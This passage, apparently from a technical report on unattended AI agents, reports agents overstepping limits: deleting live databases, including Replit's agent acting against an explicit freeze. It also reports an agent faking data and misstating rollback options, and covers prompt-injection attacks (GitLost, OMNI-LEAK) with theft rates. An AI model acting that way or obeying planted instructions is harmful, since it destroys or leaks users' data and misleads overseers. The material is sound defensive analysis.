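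Giving each agent its own account adds one more account to manage per agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites surveys that found several dozen machine identities for every human one in a typical company. It warns that companies often give such accounts long-lived credentials and never review them. An agent with its own account can also still be a confused deputy, because an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries can ask an agent that has access to them. In Microsoft's design, the agent's identity has no credentials of its own and relies on the template that created it, called a blueprint, to obtain them. That leaves fewer secrets to protect, but anyone who takes over a blueprint could probably act as every agent made from it.

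Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes AgentBound, which uses such credentials for scheduled work. The owner signs a standing delegation that sets the agent's maximum access, its schedule and a final expiry date. The agent can't act on the delegation alone. Before each run, the system checks the delegation, fetches the owner's latest rules and issues a credential for that run only. The paper proposes a way to test the design but reports no results.

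If each hourly ticket run received a credential valid for ten minutes, working credentials would exist for four hours a day instead of 24. That helps against someone who copies a credential, but not against a planted ticket, which takes effect during a run, while the credential is valid. Defending against planted text also requires limiting what the credential permits, which common formats make difficult. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the task. They add that a credential can expire halfway through a job, which could leave some customers updated and others not.

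Another remedy is to keep secrets away from the model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials for outside services and makes requests for the agent. Anthropic advises owners to store API keys as network secrets, because anyone who uses the same cloud environment can see its ordinary variables. GitHub also isolates secrets from its agents. An agent that never sees a key can't reveal it in a message, but it can still request harmful actions through the intermediary. *Delegation Without Trust* lists stolen tokens and confused deputies as separate threats. The intermediary also becomes a valuable target because it holds the keys for many agents.

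Administrators can also restrict who creates triggers. Microsoft's *Data policy example* explains how to block event triggers in Copilot Studio and gives data theft as one reason to do so. Anthropic lets a company turn off scheduled tasks for all its members, which also stops existing tasks, and lets large customers grant the permission by role. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) describes a planned setting that limits an agent's tools to the end user's credentials, with general release scheduled for August 2026. A run at 3 a.m. has no user present to log in, so the setting may disable the runs it is meant to make safer. Strict rules can also push people to build agents without telling anyone. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents and recommend that companies make the approved route the easier one.

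Expiry dates end access that everyone has forgotten, including a leaked token or a departed employee's task. However, an agent can become more dangerous long before its access expires. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, for instance when one that could only read a calendar becomes able to send email. But a company with 400 scheduled tasks and a 90-day limit would have to review more than four a day, and Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many such requests start to grant broad, lasting permissions. If nobody renews a useful task, it stops, perhaps without anyone noticing. Redpanda doesn't notify anyone when a scheduled run fails, so somebody would have to check the run history.

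## Automatic database writes and damage to data

An agent with write access to a database can damage it by deleting data, entering a false value that looks normal, repeating a change after a retry, or writing a correct value to the wrong record. Most organisations already have four safeguards against bad writes, whoever makes them. Permissions determine what each account may do to each table. Constraints are rules that stored rows must satisfy, such as a ban on empty names. A transaction groups several changes so that either all or none take effect. An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat.

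Illustrating all four kinds of damage requires giving the fictional company's ticket agent two more tasks. The agent can now change a customer's postal address or add a $20 credit to the account when a ticket contains that request. It can still change at most 50 rows per run.

### What each safeguard catches

Permissions are the strongest defence against deletion. An account that can update only certain columns, like the one described earlier, can't delete a row or drop (delete) the whole table. Constraints help a little. A foreign key requires a value to match an existing row in another table, so it can stop the agent from deleting a customer who still has orders. But some designers set the key to delete the orders too. Rolling back a transaction can undo a deletion, but only before the transaction commits and its changes become permanent.

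The limit of 50 rows per run is hard to enforce because ordinary database permissions and constraints don't count the rows a run changes. Permissions apply to tables and columns. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) explain in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* that in most databases a CHECK constraint examines one row at a time. UNIQUE and FOREIGN KEY constraints compare rows, but only to find duplicates and missing matches. The company would therefore have to count the agent's changes in custom code.

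Many organisations keep their more complicated rules in application code, and an agent that writes its own SQL, the standard database language, bypasses that code. Kalumin and Deshpande gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra a small database of students, instructors and course content. The data had to follow six rules that the database did not enforce, such as a maximum of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt left out the rules, none of the 60 pieces of SQL that the models wrote checked anything. This is unsurprising because the models had not been told the rules, but an agent that sees only the database will often not know them either.

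When the prompt listed the rules, 55 of 60 answers included a check, but in 40 of those 55, a write that broke a rule would change nothing and raise no error. An unattended agent could mistake this for success and report a change that never happened. Some checks also had a timing problem. If two runs count an instructor's advisees at the same moment and both find four, each can add one, leaving six. Only one answer used the general remedy, which makes simultaneous transactions behave as if they ran one after another. Kalumin and Deshpande looked for such problems by inspecting the SQL and did not observe actual violations.

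A retry can cause damage when the first write succeeded but its confirmation was lost. Labeling an account "likely to cancel" twice does no harm, but adding a credit twice costs the company $20. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for agents' tools that computes an idempotency key from chosen fields of each request. If the same key recurs within 24 hours (the default), the tool returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action.

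The fields in the key determine which credits the system treats as duplicates. If they include the agent's written reason for the credit, a retry with different wording gets a new key and the customer gets a second credit. If they include only the customer and the amount, a customer owed two credits of the same amount on the same day gets only one. A key made from the customer, the amount and the ticket number would avoid both problems here, as long as the retry comes within the 24 hours.

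Writes to the wrong record are difficult to catch because both the value and the record are real. For example, if two customers are called Maria Lopez, the agent might give one of them the other's new address. A UNIQUE constraint might catch a copied email address, but it is unsuitable for home addresses because two customers can live in the same house. Some databases can restrict an account to certain rows. If the run can change only customers with an open ticket, the database blocks the mistake unless both women have open tickets.

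| Damage | Permissions | Constraints | Transactions | Idempotency keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Block it if the account has no right to delete | Block some deletions that other rows depend on | Can undo it before the commit | No help |
| False but valid value | Limit which columns it can affect | No help | No help | No help |
| Repeated write | No help | Catch duplicates of values that must be unique | No help after the first commit | Catch it if the key matches in time |
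| Correct value in the wrong record | Can limit which rows it affects | Catch some clashes between unique values | No help | No help |

Transactions do little in this table because they protect against incomplete updates, not incorrect ones. A transaction around a whole batch of 50 changes prevents a half-finished update if the agent crashes after 30, but it still commits all 50 if they are wrong.

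### Deletions on record

Deletion is the best documented of the four kinds of damage. No published account of the four cases below describes a run started by a schedule or an API call, and in at least two of the cases the owner was following the session. The cases show how much harm broad write access can do, but not how much the absence of a person adds to that harm.

| Date and victim | Agent | Access | Effect | Recovery | Person present? |
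|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, SaaStr | Replit's agent | One database for testing and live use | Deleted the live database | The owner recovered the data | Apparently away at the time |
| 26 February 2026, DataTalks.Club | Claude Code | Control of live cloud infrastructure | Deleted the database, its snapshots and the surrounding systems | Amazon restored the data after 24 hours | Yes, and he let the command run |
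| 24 April 2026, PocketOS | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | An account-wide token from an unrelated file | Deleted the live database | The hosting company recovered it within days | Unclear |
| 28 July 2026, a personal website | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | Direct access to the live database | Reset all 22 tables | The owner recovered or rebuilt most of the content | He had started the session and was getting its messages |

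In 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change code without permission. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin ordered a freeze and later returned to find the data gone. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr concludes that companies should test their recovery procedures rather than rely on what an agent says about them.

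heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Replit then used the same database for previews, tests and live use. The app was only a demo, but it contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of development and live databases.

A person was at the keyboard throughout the February case. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online course platform, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on his new laptop. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates.

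Grigorev told Claude Code to delete the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old laptop for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, whose state file listed the live course platform, and then proposed to destroy everything that Terraform managed. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the agent had switched state files, so he let it go ahead. The platform held two and a half years of coursework, including a table of 1,943,200 answers. A request for approval would probably not have helped, because he had already seen the plan and thought it was right.

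On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). In a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential problem and set out to delete a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything.

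Railway, the hosting company, disputes part of this account. Crane says that its tokens can't be restricted. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Railway had separate offsite copies, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that the data was recovered. Deletions through Railway's API used to take effect immediately but can now be reversed for 48 hours.

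The July 2026 case involved Prisma, a tool for managing databases. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that older versions of Prisma use a disposable "shadow" database and wipe it at the start of every run. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the outdated files Prisma used to rebuild the database didn't include them.

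Madden blames tools more than agents, and his post promotes a new version of Prisma that has no reset command. But he rightly points out that warnings often include the option that overrides them. In another case he describes, an agent dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the live database.

The agents in the February, April and July cases meant to delete duplicates, a test volume and a disposable database, respectively. Each chose a command that might have been reasonable for a different target. This is the same mistake as confusing two customers called Maria Lopez, but it affects a whole database. Separate credentials for test and live systems would probably have prevented all three deletions, whether or not a person was watching.

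When an agent deletes a table during an unattended run, nobody is there to refuse the command beforehand or start recovery quickly. A person who notices afterwards can't limit the damage much, because the command takes only seconds or minutes. Repeated runs add little to the damage, because a second run can't delete the same table again. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports a case closer to an unattended run, though the agent deleted files on a production server, not a database. The headline's "unsupervised" also doesn't establish that a person would have stopped it.

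Eve Security, a security vendor, deliberately caused a deletion in a controlled demo. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a coding agent in Cursor that received a ticket and loaded a skill for handling tickets. The skill contained an instruction to drop a table of insurance claims, and the agent followed it. Because the instruction was in the skill, an attacker who could only write tickets could not have carried out this attack.

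Migdal argues that database permissions don't solve the problem because they usually belong to a service account (an account for programs), which has the same permissions whether a person, a script or an agent is using it. This argument holds for an account that can drop tables, but an account that could only update a few columns would have stopped this attack, regardless of who or what was using it. Migdal also reports no success rate, so the demo shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

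### Why a false address passes every check

False values are harder to notice than an empty database, which Crane reported to Railway within ten minutes. TechTarget reports that before the Replit deletion, Lemkin complained that the company's agent was hiding bugs by "creating fake data, fake reports". He was working with the agent every day and looking for faults, whereas an hourly run may have nobody checking its output.

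A stranger could open a ticket in the name of customer 4182 and give a new postal address. If the agent believes the ticket and requests the change, the database goes through its checks:

1. The agent's account may update the address column.
2. The address is not empty and fits the column.
3. The postcode has the right pattern for the country.
4. The country code matches a row in the table of countries.
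5. Customer 4182 exists, and the number is still unique.
6. The idempotency key is new.

The address passes all six checks, and the transaction commits. The customer doesn't live there, but nothing in the database shows this. The company could also look up the address in a postal register, but that would only confirm that the address exists, and a thief who wants someone else's parcels will give a real address.

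Proposals to extend transactions to agents have the same difficulty. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) represents an agent's work as a sequence of steps

τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩, where rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ)

At each step i, the model receives context cᵢ, takes action aᵢ and gets feedback fᵢ from that action. The system commits the whole sequence only if it meets the conditions of the task and preserves the rules about what the data mean. Otherwise, the system undoes the effects so far or compensates for them with further actions.

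Someone still has to turn those conditions into tests that a program can run. The ticket company might require that every new address appear in a ticket from the customer whose record changes. This test would catch an address the model invented and the mix-up between the two Marias. It would accept the stranger's address, because the stranger wrote it in a ticket under customer 4182's name.

### How a false row spreads

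Suppose the agent writes the false address at 3 a.m. on Monday. At 6 a.m. a warehouse program reads the table and prints a label, and the customer's parcel goes to the stranger. An accounting program copies the address for its invoices. A weekly sales report counts the customer in the wrong region, and a manager uses the report to plan deliveries. By then the error is in several places. An employee who doubts the customer table and checks the accounting system finds the same address there, which makes the address seem correct.

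Later agent runs also read the table. When the real customer asks about the missing parcel and mentions her correct address, the agent may notice that it doesn't match the one on file and treat her as the impostor. An agent with its own memory may keep the false address even after someone corrects the table.

The false row also enters the backups. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. With all three schedules switched on, a company that notices Monday's error on Thursday still has clean daily copies. If it notices after ten days, every daily copy contains the false address, and the newest clean copy is a weekly one made up to seven days before the error. Restoring that copy would take the whole database back 10 to 17 days. After 89 days, no scheduled copy from before the error remains.

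### Restoring a backup or repairing rows

Restoring a backup returns all data to an earlier state, so valid changes are lost along with bad ones. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which warns that a rollback discards all changes made after the chosen point, including changes to the database. PocketOS had this problem before Railway recovered its data. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and customers who had joined since then no longer had accounts, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them. He spent a day helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

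For the ticket agent, the choice depends on how many good changes a restore would discard. Let D be the detection delay in days, b the age in days of the last clean backup when the damage began, and g the number of good changes a day by other people and programs. Let c be the minutes it takes to re-enter one lost change and r the minutes it takes to repair one false row. At 1,200 false rows a day, the work in minutes is

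restore = c × g × (D + b)

repair = r × 1,200 × D

A three-day delay produces the 3,600 false rows calculated earlier. If the last clean backup was 12 hours old when the damage began and the company makes 2,000 good changes a day, a restore discards 7,000 of them. At five minutes per item, re-entering those changes would take about 583 hours, while repairing the false rows would take 300. When both kinds of item take the same time, restoring takes less work only if the company makes fewer than about 1,030 good changes a day. All of these figures are assumptions, and a company that can replay its good changes from a log would need much less work for a restore.

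Combining the two methods is usually better. The company can load the backup into a separate database and copy only the old addresses of the 3,600 affected customers into the live table. If the table has 200,000 customers and the 7,000 good changes are spread evenly among them, about 3.5% of the affected rows, or 126, will also include a good change. At five minutes each, one person could check those in about 10.5 hours. Customers who write tickets probably change their details more often than others, so the real number could be higher.

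This works only if the company knows which rows the agent changed. Without a log, it would have to compare the backup with the live table and sort up to 10,600 differences into good and bad. That would take nearly 900 hours at the same rate, longer than restoring the backup and re-entering every lost change.

Neither method corrects copies in other systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that researchers have studied coordinated rollback for databases and for cloud applications, but not across the mix of systems a single agent can access. It also requires that undoing one agent's work not undo another's. Restoring the customer table fails this requirement if a billing agent has been updating the same table correctly. The restore also leaves the false address in the accounting system and doesn't recover the parcel already delivered to the stranger.

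The company should pause the schedule and remove any planted ticket before it restores anything. If the same database records which tickets the agent has read, restoring Sunday's copy erases the record that the agent read Monday's planted ticket, and the next hourly run will process it again.

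## Automatic delivery of results and leaks of data

The ticket agent could leak customers' billing details every hour, when it posts its summary to the chat channel and serves the same result to MCP clients. A company can correct a false address in its customer table, but it can't undo a leak once people have read the details. An owner who carefully checks the agent's database writes may still overlook the summary, because it looks like a report on the work. Delivering the summary is also an action, because the agent chooses the content and software sends it to people or programs outside the run. The limit of 50 rows per run doesn't prevent a leak, because it applies to the rows the agent changes, not the rows it reads.

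Delivering results can leak data even without an attack. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a case that the security company Glow discovered. Developers at more than 300 organisations had asked coding agents to show that a change to a user interface worked. Because GitHub accepted image uploads for pull requests only through a browser and the agents worked from a command line, some of them put the screenshots in public repositories instead. The images included customer billing records and unreleased features. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

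Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains why companies didn't notice the published screenshots. The agents linked the images from private pull requests, so the developers saw the before-and-after pictures they had asked for. In 93% of cases the public repository belonged to an employee's personal account, where checks on the company's own GitHub organisation would not find it. The developers had requested this work, so these weren't necessarily unattended runs. An agent that delivers results on a schedule can also put images in a public repository, and it is even less likely that someone will ask where they are stored.

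### The three-part leak test

Deliberate theft takes more than a careless choice of channel. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for it. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent. Applied to a single run, they are:

1. The run can read private data.
2. The run reads text that an outsider can write.
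3. The run can send data through a channel that an outsider can read.

An attacker can use a run to steal data only if the run can read private data, reads outside text and has an outgoing channel. Without private data, a hijacked agent has nothing secret to send. Without outside text, the attacker can't tell the agent what to send. Without an outgoing channel, the agent may collect the data, but the attacker never receives it.

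The ticket agent needs private data and outside text to do its job, so its safety depends on whether its output can carry data to outsiders. Willison counts web requests, images that load from another site and links that a user might click as ways to send data out, because the web address itself can contain stolen data. If the chat service loads images from any site, a summary can therefore pass data to an outsider even when all 200 members of the chat channel are employees. A database write can also leak data, for instance if the agent updates a field that customers see on their account pages.

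According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all of the attacks that researchers had reported on their products, usually by closing the outgoing channel. This is often the easiest part to remove, since people want agents to read their private files and incoming mail. But a vendor can close only the channels in its own product. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and one tool may supply the channel that another lacks. In 2025, GitHub's MCP server had all three parts because it could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests.

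The test covers theft but not accidents such as the screenshot case. Nobody planted any text in that case, so keeping outsiders' text away from the agents would have made no difference, but limiting what they could capture or where they could publish would have helped.

Microsoft uses a stricter rule for agents that process untrusted GitHub content. It treats them as high-risk if they also have at least one of the following: access to secrets, tools that read files, or a way to communicate with the outside. This rule will flag some harmless tasks, but it also allows for owners who have overlooked a channel. Microsoft began this research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors.

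### GitLost

In *GitLost*, a Noma Security post of 6 July 2026, Levi describes a demonstration against an agent that had all three parts. The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets a team write an agent's instructions in plain language and start it when something happens in a repository. This agent started when someone assigned an issue, which is a bug report or request that others can discuss. It read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

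The attack began when the researchers, acting as outsiders, opened an issue in a public repository. The issue looked like an ordinary business request but contained instructions for the agent. A GitHub automation assigned the issue, which started the run. The agent then fetched the READMEs (files that introduce a project) from a public repository and a private one, and posted their contents in a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read them. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the attack targeted a third repository, also public, which had no README.

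The attacker needed no access to the organisation and no programming skill. GitHub's safeguards against this kind of disclosure failed. Levi tested several variations before the attack worked, and did not report a success rate.

The leak depended on how the workflow was configured. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that an agent workflow can't read other repositories unless someone creates an access token that covers them and adds it to the workflow. Without that token, the agent could have followed the instructions in the same issue and still had no private file to post. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to the setup, while Noma presents it as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature.

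A workflow that answers strangers in public shouldn't have a token that can read private code. But a team might add one for an ordinary reason, such as letting the agent answer questions about a product whose code is in several repositories. The agent would work well until somebody planted an instruction. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends GitHub Apps for access across repositories, partly because an owner can restrict their permissions more finely than a personal token's.

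GitLost was also a demonstration by researchers. The published run is in an account whose name includes Levi's first name and "Noma", and the private repository was called "testlocal", so apparently no outside organisation lost data. The case shows that data can leak this way, but not that anyone has used the method to steal a company's data or that many companies have a workflow set up like this.

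Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub did not respond to The Register's request for comment and had not added Noma's proposed documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had warned in its March account of the feature's security design that a hijacked agent could put secrets into public issues, pull requests and comments. The design isolates the agent and passes its proposed comments through a separate process, but this workflow permitted the agent to comment on the issue.

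GitHub also offers a way to keep outsiders' text from the agent. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, GitHub Next, describes a setting that filters content by how far the project trusts it. The strictest level in its examples admits only content that has been reviewed and merged into the project's main code. An agent that sorts incoming issues can't use that level because it would receive none of them. For such agents, GitHub Next suggests a looser level that excludes first-time accounts but admits regular contributors. That would probably stop a stranger with a new account, but not an attacker who had first made a few useful contributions.

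### How the channels differ

The damage from GitLost would have been much smaller if the agent had written the same README to a private log. Channels differ in who can read them, how long they keep data and whether the owner can take it back.

| Channel | Audience | Permanence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private log | The owner and administrators | Until someone deletes it or its retention period ends | Usually possible, if few people have opened it |
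| Chat channel | All members, including guests and often people who join later | Usually stays in a searchable history | Deletion removes the message, but not what people have read or copied |
| Email | The recipients and anyone they forward it to | A copy in every mailbox | Unreliable once it leaves the company |
| Public comment | Anyone on the internet | Copies can outlast the original | Deletion removes the original, but not copies in search engines or notification emails |
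| MCP client | The connected agent, its user and anyone who gets that agent's output | Depends on what the client stores | The sender can't remove it from a conversation that has already received it |

Recall matters most in unattended runs because problems are detected late. With the three-day delay assumed earlier, the ticket agent would post 72 summaries before anyone noticed a problem. Deleting them all would take minutes but would do little, because 200 people would already have had three days to read them.

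Each run that writes false rows to a database adds to the repair work, but a leaked password can do its full damage the first time the wrong person reads it. For a small secret, the chance that even one run is compromised therefore matters more than the number of compromised runs that follow. The company can replace a leaked password, but not personal data such as a customer's date of birth.

A private log is the safest of these channels, but it may hold more than the summary does, including every ticket and customer record the agent opened. If a company gives a large support team access to the logs for troubleshooting, everyone on that team can read whatever data they contain.

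### When readers have less access than the run

The ticket agent reads the customer table with the database engineer's account and posts a summary to a channel of 200 people, most of whom have no such account. If the summary mentions that a customer has disputed an invoice, everyone in the channel learns it. No attacker is involved, and each permission works as intended. The database lets the engineer's account read the record, and the chat service lets the agent post the message. Neither system checks whether the people who read the message may see the record.

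The missing check is easy to write down. Let R be the set of people who can read the channel, and let A(d) be the set of people entitled to see a piece of data d. A message that contains the pieces d₁ to dₖ is safe to post only if

R ⊆ A(d₁) ∩ … ∩ A(dₖ)

Every reader of an automatically delivered summary must be entitled to see all the information in it. Suppose a channel has 200 members, of whom 40 may see payment disputes, 25 may see legal complaints, and 10 may see both. If a summary posted there mentions one of each, only those 10 members are entitled to see all of it. Summaries are especially prone to this problem because they are meant to combine information from many places.

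If the engineer wrote the summary herself, she would probably leave out the legal complaint, or send it only to the people handling it. In a scheduled run, the saved prompt has to include instructions for this. A prompt that suits the channel today can become unsuitable next month if someone adds a contractor, who can then read the results even though nobody has changed the task.

Much of a company's data has depended on this kind of human discretion. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who argues that a private repository was an organisational boundary that held only while every reader was a human employee, and "was never a security boundary". This is slightly overstated, since access controls do stop outsiders from opening private code directly. But they don't govern what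 an authorised reader does next, and outsiders may be able to instruct an agent that has access.

### Results that another agent reads

An MCP client adds the text it receives to another model's context, alongside that model's existing instructions. The model may then act on an odd sentence in a ticket summary that might only puzzle a human reader.

Suppose the finance team uses an assistant that can read invoices, send email and fetch the ticket summary through MCP. A stranger files a ticket containing a planted instruction. The ticket agent doesn't follow the instruction but quotes the ticket in its summary, and the finance assistant reads the quotation and follows the instruction. The stranger has then reached invoices that the ticket agent couldn't open. Together the two agents have private data, outside text and an outgoing channel, but a reviewer who applied the three-part test to each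 agent separately might have passed both, since the ticket agent can't send anything outside the company and the finance assistant appears to read only internal sources.

The 2025 attack on users of GitHub's MCP server worked similarly. BeyondMachines' *github ai integration allows attackers to access private repository data* explains that a planted issue did nothing until a user asked an agent to look through a project's open issues. The agent could then read the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request. The outside text there came straight from a public page, whereas the finance assistant gets it from the company's own agent, so its builder may see no reason to treat it as untrusted.

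The company can reduce this risk by providing fixed fields instead of prose. A customer number and a yes-or-no mark for "likely to cancel" cannot contain an instruction, although the mark may be wrong. However, the finance assistant no longer receives the reason the customer is unhappy.

### OMNI-LEAK

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a single planted text can spread through cooperating agents. In the system tested, a user talks to an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and passes it to other agents. One turns questions into database queries, and another sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. Only privileged users can reach the private table. For other users, the database agent can't even tell that it exists.

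The attacker, who is not allowed to see the social security numbers, plants text in the public table. When a privileged user later asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in, the database agent reads the planted text along with the answer. If the attack works, the database agent retrieves the social security numbers and gets the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker. Access control works as designed but does not prevent the leak, because every query runs with the rights of a user who may see the data.

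A schedule would also help this attacker, because an hourly task with its owner's access is in effect a privileged user who asks the same question 24 times a day. Naik and colleagues left out how the text gets into the table, but they mention that it could come from a customer complaint that software files automatically. That closely resembles the ticket company's situation.

The study tested five models with ten attacks, each with and without using knowledge of the database's layout. Combining these with five harmless questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions gave 3,000 runs per model. A theft counted only if the correct numbers arrived at the attacker's address. The table gives the average number of questions per successful theft, with the range across the three databases.

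| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no thefts in the others | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

Hiding the database's layout helped only somewhat, and a larger database gave no consistent protection. When the attacker didn't know the layout of the smallest database, GPT-4.1 leaked the numbers once per 42 questions. At that rate, an hourly run that read the planted text each time would leak them in less than two days on average, assuming a typical mix of the ten attacks. One attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 about once in every 10 to 17 questions, while three others almost never did.

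Claude Sonnet 4 never sent the private data by email, but it did leak it through the database. In a version without the email agent, the attacks tried to make the system copy the private data into the public table, and Sonnet 4 leaked it about once in every 78 to 500 questions, depending on the database. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training made it wary of messages to suspicious addresses. An owner who tests an agent only on email may miss a leak through a database write.

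Attacks succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions when Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction, and Sonnet 4 no longer detected the threat. When the roles were reversed, attacks rarely or never worked. An MCP client that receives a summary is in the same position as the orchestrator, so a robust model in the client may not make up for a weak one that reads the original text.

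All five models date from 2025, and newer ones did much better in the tests described earlier, but the ten attacks were also fixed in advance. The attacks also made GPT-4.1 less accurate on harmless questions. It answered 92% to 100% of them correctly without planted text and only 62% to 78% with it. A scheduled run has no user at the keyboard who might notice the bad answers and investigate.

### Controls on delivery

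The simplest control is a fixed list of recipients. A rule that allowed email only to the company's own domain would have stopped every theft by email in OMNI-LEAK. A fixed list works badly when the trigger determines the destination. According to a December 2025 version of the documentation for GitHub Next's *safe outputs*, an agent could by default post one comment, on the issue or pull request that started the run. This limit keeps a hijacked agent from posting throughout a project. In GitLost, however, the attacker had opened that issue and could collect the file by returning to it. An agent that replies automatically to support tickets has the same weakness, because every reply goes to whoever wrote the ticket. A fixed list also doesn't prevent leaks when the audience it allows is too large.

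Checking the audience against the data addresses that problem more directly, but the software has to know where each part of a summary came from, which requires the formal tracking of private data discussed later. A cruder method is to let the run read only what every recipient may see. A run that posts a public comment could then read only public data, which would have prevented the GitLost disclosure. The ticket company could split its run into two tasks. The first reads tickets, marks accounts and reports only to a private log. The second receives only totals and posts to the chat channel that 37 tickets arrived and six accounts are at risk. This second task has no customer details to leak and reads no text written by strangers. The channel gets a less useful summary, and anyone who needs names has to look them up with their own account.

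Redaction removes sensitive details from a result before delivery. It works best for data with a recognisable form, such as card numbers or the social security numbers in OMNI-LEAK. A private README, or the news that a customer plans to close an office, gives a filter no pattern to match. Tools that catch passwords in code also don't scan images, as Heaton points out about the leaked screenshots. An attacker can have the agent encode a secret so that a filter doesn't recognise it, so redaction helps more with honest mistakes than with theft. Even then, it can miss a lot. Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security, and a filter that catches 95% of private details misses more than one a day if every hourly summary contains one.

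Removing links and images from a summary prevents data from leaking through web addresses. A link can send data out even when nobody clicks it, because some chat services automatically fetch the page to show a preview. Readers lose little if the company keeps links to its own ticket system and removes the rest. But this control covers only the message, so a hijacked run can still send data out through another tool if the agent has one that can make web requests. People in the channel can also still read whatever the text contains.

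A private draft goes to one person, who decides whether to publish it. GitHub describes an agent that drafts documentation for the developer tool Aspire and names the engineer who made the original change as the reviewer. The team merged 82 of these drafts in 30 days, and the median time to merge was 44.8 hours. That delay is acceptable for documentation, but with hourly ticket summaries, about 45 would be waiting for review at any time, and the newest one in the channel would be almost two days old. This kind of review would work better for a daily summary.

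Every part of the draft also has to be private. In the screenshot leak, the pull requests were private and waiting for a reviewer, but the images in them were already on the public internet. A company that relies on drafts therefore has to stop the agent from publishing anything, including attachments, while it prepares them.

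## Memory that carries a compromise from one run to the next

If each run of the ticket agent starts with only the saved prompt and the new tickets, a planted ticket can mislead only the run that reads it. If the agent keeps notes, the same ticket can also mislead later runs that read only honest tickets. At the 0.5% chance of compromise per run assumed earlier, a month of hourly runs would include 3.6 bad runs on average. But if the first bad run leaves a note that misleads every run after it, the average rises to about 526 of the month's 720 runs. Real notes are less reliable than that, but two experiments from 2026 found that they can often mislead later runs.

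### What a run remembers

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on Monday the agent reads a stranger's ticket falsely stating that the company now gives refunds for 90 days instead of 30. On Thursday the support manager asks the agent how long customers have to return something. Its answer depends on what its context (the text the model receives) still contains from Monday.

A fresh run starts with its saved prompt and nothing from earlier runs. A false statement in Monday's run disappears when that run ends, unless the agent copied it into a database or document that a later run will read.

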